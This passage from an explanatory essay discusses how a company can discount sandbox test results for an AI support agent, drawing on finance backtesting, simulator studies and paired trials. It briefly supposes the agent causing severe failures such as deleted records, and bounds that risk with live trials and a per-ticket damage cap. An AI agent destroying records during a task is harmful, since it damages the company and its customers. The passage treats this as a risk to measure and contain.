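These profits leave out severe failures, such as deleted records. The 100 live tickets had none, so by the rule of three up to 3% of tickets could end in one. If software limits the damage from any ticket to $50, severe failures cost at most $1.50 per ticket on average, which is more than the expected profit. The 1,000 sandbox runs also had none, but the company should count them only if the sandbox contained everything the agent could damage in live use.

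The agent is promising enough to keep testing, but the company shouldn't launch it at full volume yet. The next step is to let it handle 1,000 live tickets, a tenth of the following month's total, with the $50 limit still in place. If 3% of them ended in a severe failure, the damage would be at most about $1,500. If none did, the bound would fall to 15 cents per ticket. The larger trial would also lower the standard error of the success rate to about 1.5 points and partly test the effect of volume.

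### Success rates, rankings, profit and safety

The paired correction is the right method for a success rate. The company should report the estimate with its range, the date, the mix of tasks, and the versions of the model, harness and simulator.

A ranking may need no discount, since a sandbox that overstates every agent's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Giving all the agents the same tasks matters more, because it makes the ranking more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) applies the same idea to random seeds, which fix the chance events in a simulation. Sharing seeds makes a comparison more precise if the same seeds tend to help or hurt both agents. Suppose one agent scores 78% and another 75%. If they attempt different sets of 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points. If they attempt the same 300 tasks and get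 different outcomes on 15% of them, it is 2.2 points.

Discounts can still differ between agents, as they did in the multilingual test where Qwen beat GPT-5 in English and lost to it in Chinese. A company can use the sandbox to eliminate clearly weak agents, but it needs live pairs for each finalist.

Simulated comparisons can also look more accurate than they are. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, used a language model to rerun 67 past marketing experiments from a large online retailer. Each had measured whether a new version of some marketing material attracted more clicks than the old one. For each experiment, the model simulated how 1,000 of the real customers would respond to both versions, based on their profiles. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time.

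Always predicting that the new version would win was right 57% of the time, and the simulator leaned towards that prediction. Most effects were small compared with the noise, so even a repeat of the real experiment would agree with the original only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulator can tell which version is better.

A profit forecast depends on the size of an effect as well as its direction, and the simulated effects were much too large. Hut and Masoero had the simulator predict customers' activity in the period before each experiment, when the real activity was already known, and used the errors to correct its later predictions. In 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold, which would make a profit forecast far more realistic. The reduction is weaker evidence that the correction helps in choosing between versions,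 since most true effects were small and predicting no effect would also have removed much of the error.

A forecast of an agent's profit needs corrections for the success rate, the volume, the value of each success and the cost of each failure. Because profit is what remains after costs, a modest error in any of these four can equal a large share of the profit.

A safety claim shouldn't rest on a discounted average. If an agent never causes a severe failure in the sandbox, its sandbox results don't vary, so they have no correlation with live failures and the paired correction can't use them. *Sim2Val* limits its method to averages and says that developers must study extreme results and known failure modes separately. The company should report the highest failure rate that its live trials can't rule out, along with the limit on damage. A severe failure in the sandbox is a strong reason not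 to deploy, even if the sandbox is unrealistic in other ways.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

**Competition.** Imitators erode a trading strategy's profits, but a support agent doesn't get worse at issuing refunds because another company has deployed one too. Some agents do have rivals, though, and may compete with them to buy advertising space, book scarce seats, or find software flaws. An agent that screens for fraud has opponents who study what it lets through. For these agents, the gap is likely to grow after launch, and a trial in the first month will understate it. Market data can't show how quickly it will grow, because that depends on who the rivals are and what they can gain.

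Investors can add up gains and losses because both are in dollars, but the company in the support example had to assign a $4 cost to a failed ticket. If an annoyed customer costs it $6 instead, the break-even success rate rises from 50% to 59%, and the expected profit falls from $1.20 to 50 cents. A paired trial can't detect this error because the number of successes stays the same. The company should repeat the calculation with several plausible costs and see whether the decision changes.

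Even the success rate depends on who judges it, as the disagreements between participants and the automatic grader in Zhou and colleagues' study showed.

Harvey and Liu needed to cut one strategy's Sharpe ratio only slightly, largely because its record was about 87 years long. A company may change its agent's model, prompt and tools several times in a year, and each change can alter the gap between sandbox and live results.

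The discount can also change with the simulated customer. *MIMESIS* (2026) compares simulated customers with people on τ-bench and reports a calibration error of 18.8 points when GPT-5.5 plays the customer and 6.9 points for the paper's own simulator, so a discount measured with one would be wrong for the other. Choosing the more realistic simulator doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), with Llama 3.1 8B playing the customer, the version without a personal profile came closest to the 61% success rate with people, although such versions often scored lower on realism.

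A small new trial can't confirm that an old discount still holds. In the ticket example, the sandbox overstated success by ten points in the 100 pairs, with a standard error of about four. Two such measurements would have to differ by more than 11 points before the company could be confident that the gap had changed. It is safer to give the discount an expiry date, end it early after any major change, and send a few random tickets through both the sandbox and live use every week.

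### Finance percentages not to copy

| Figure | What it describes | Why it doesn't apply to an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Investors' customary cut to a backtested Sharpe ratio | It ignores the strength of the evidence and is a poor rule even for trading |
| 73% | Median fall in the Sharpe ratio of banks' products after launch | It may include worse markets, and it reflects how many versions the banks tried |
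| 58% | Fall in the returns of published trading strategies after publication | It includes the effect of investors copying them |
| 26% | Fall in those returns before publication | It comes from studies with 27 years of data on average, while an agent may have a few hundred tasks |
| 10 points a year | Gap between Value Line's paper portfolio and its fund | It depends on how often the fund traded and how closely it followed the rankings |

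Losing 73% of a success rate is also much more extreme than losing 73% of a Sharpe ratio. A success rate of zero means the agent fails at everything, while a Sharpe ratio of zero means only that the strategy does no better than government debt, and the ratio can be negative.

A 73% cut would lower the support agent's 78% to 21%, far below anything in the live results. Halving it would give 39%. Both figures are below the agent's break-even point of 50%, so the company would have rejected an agent that probably makes money on ordinary tickets.
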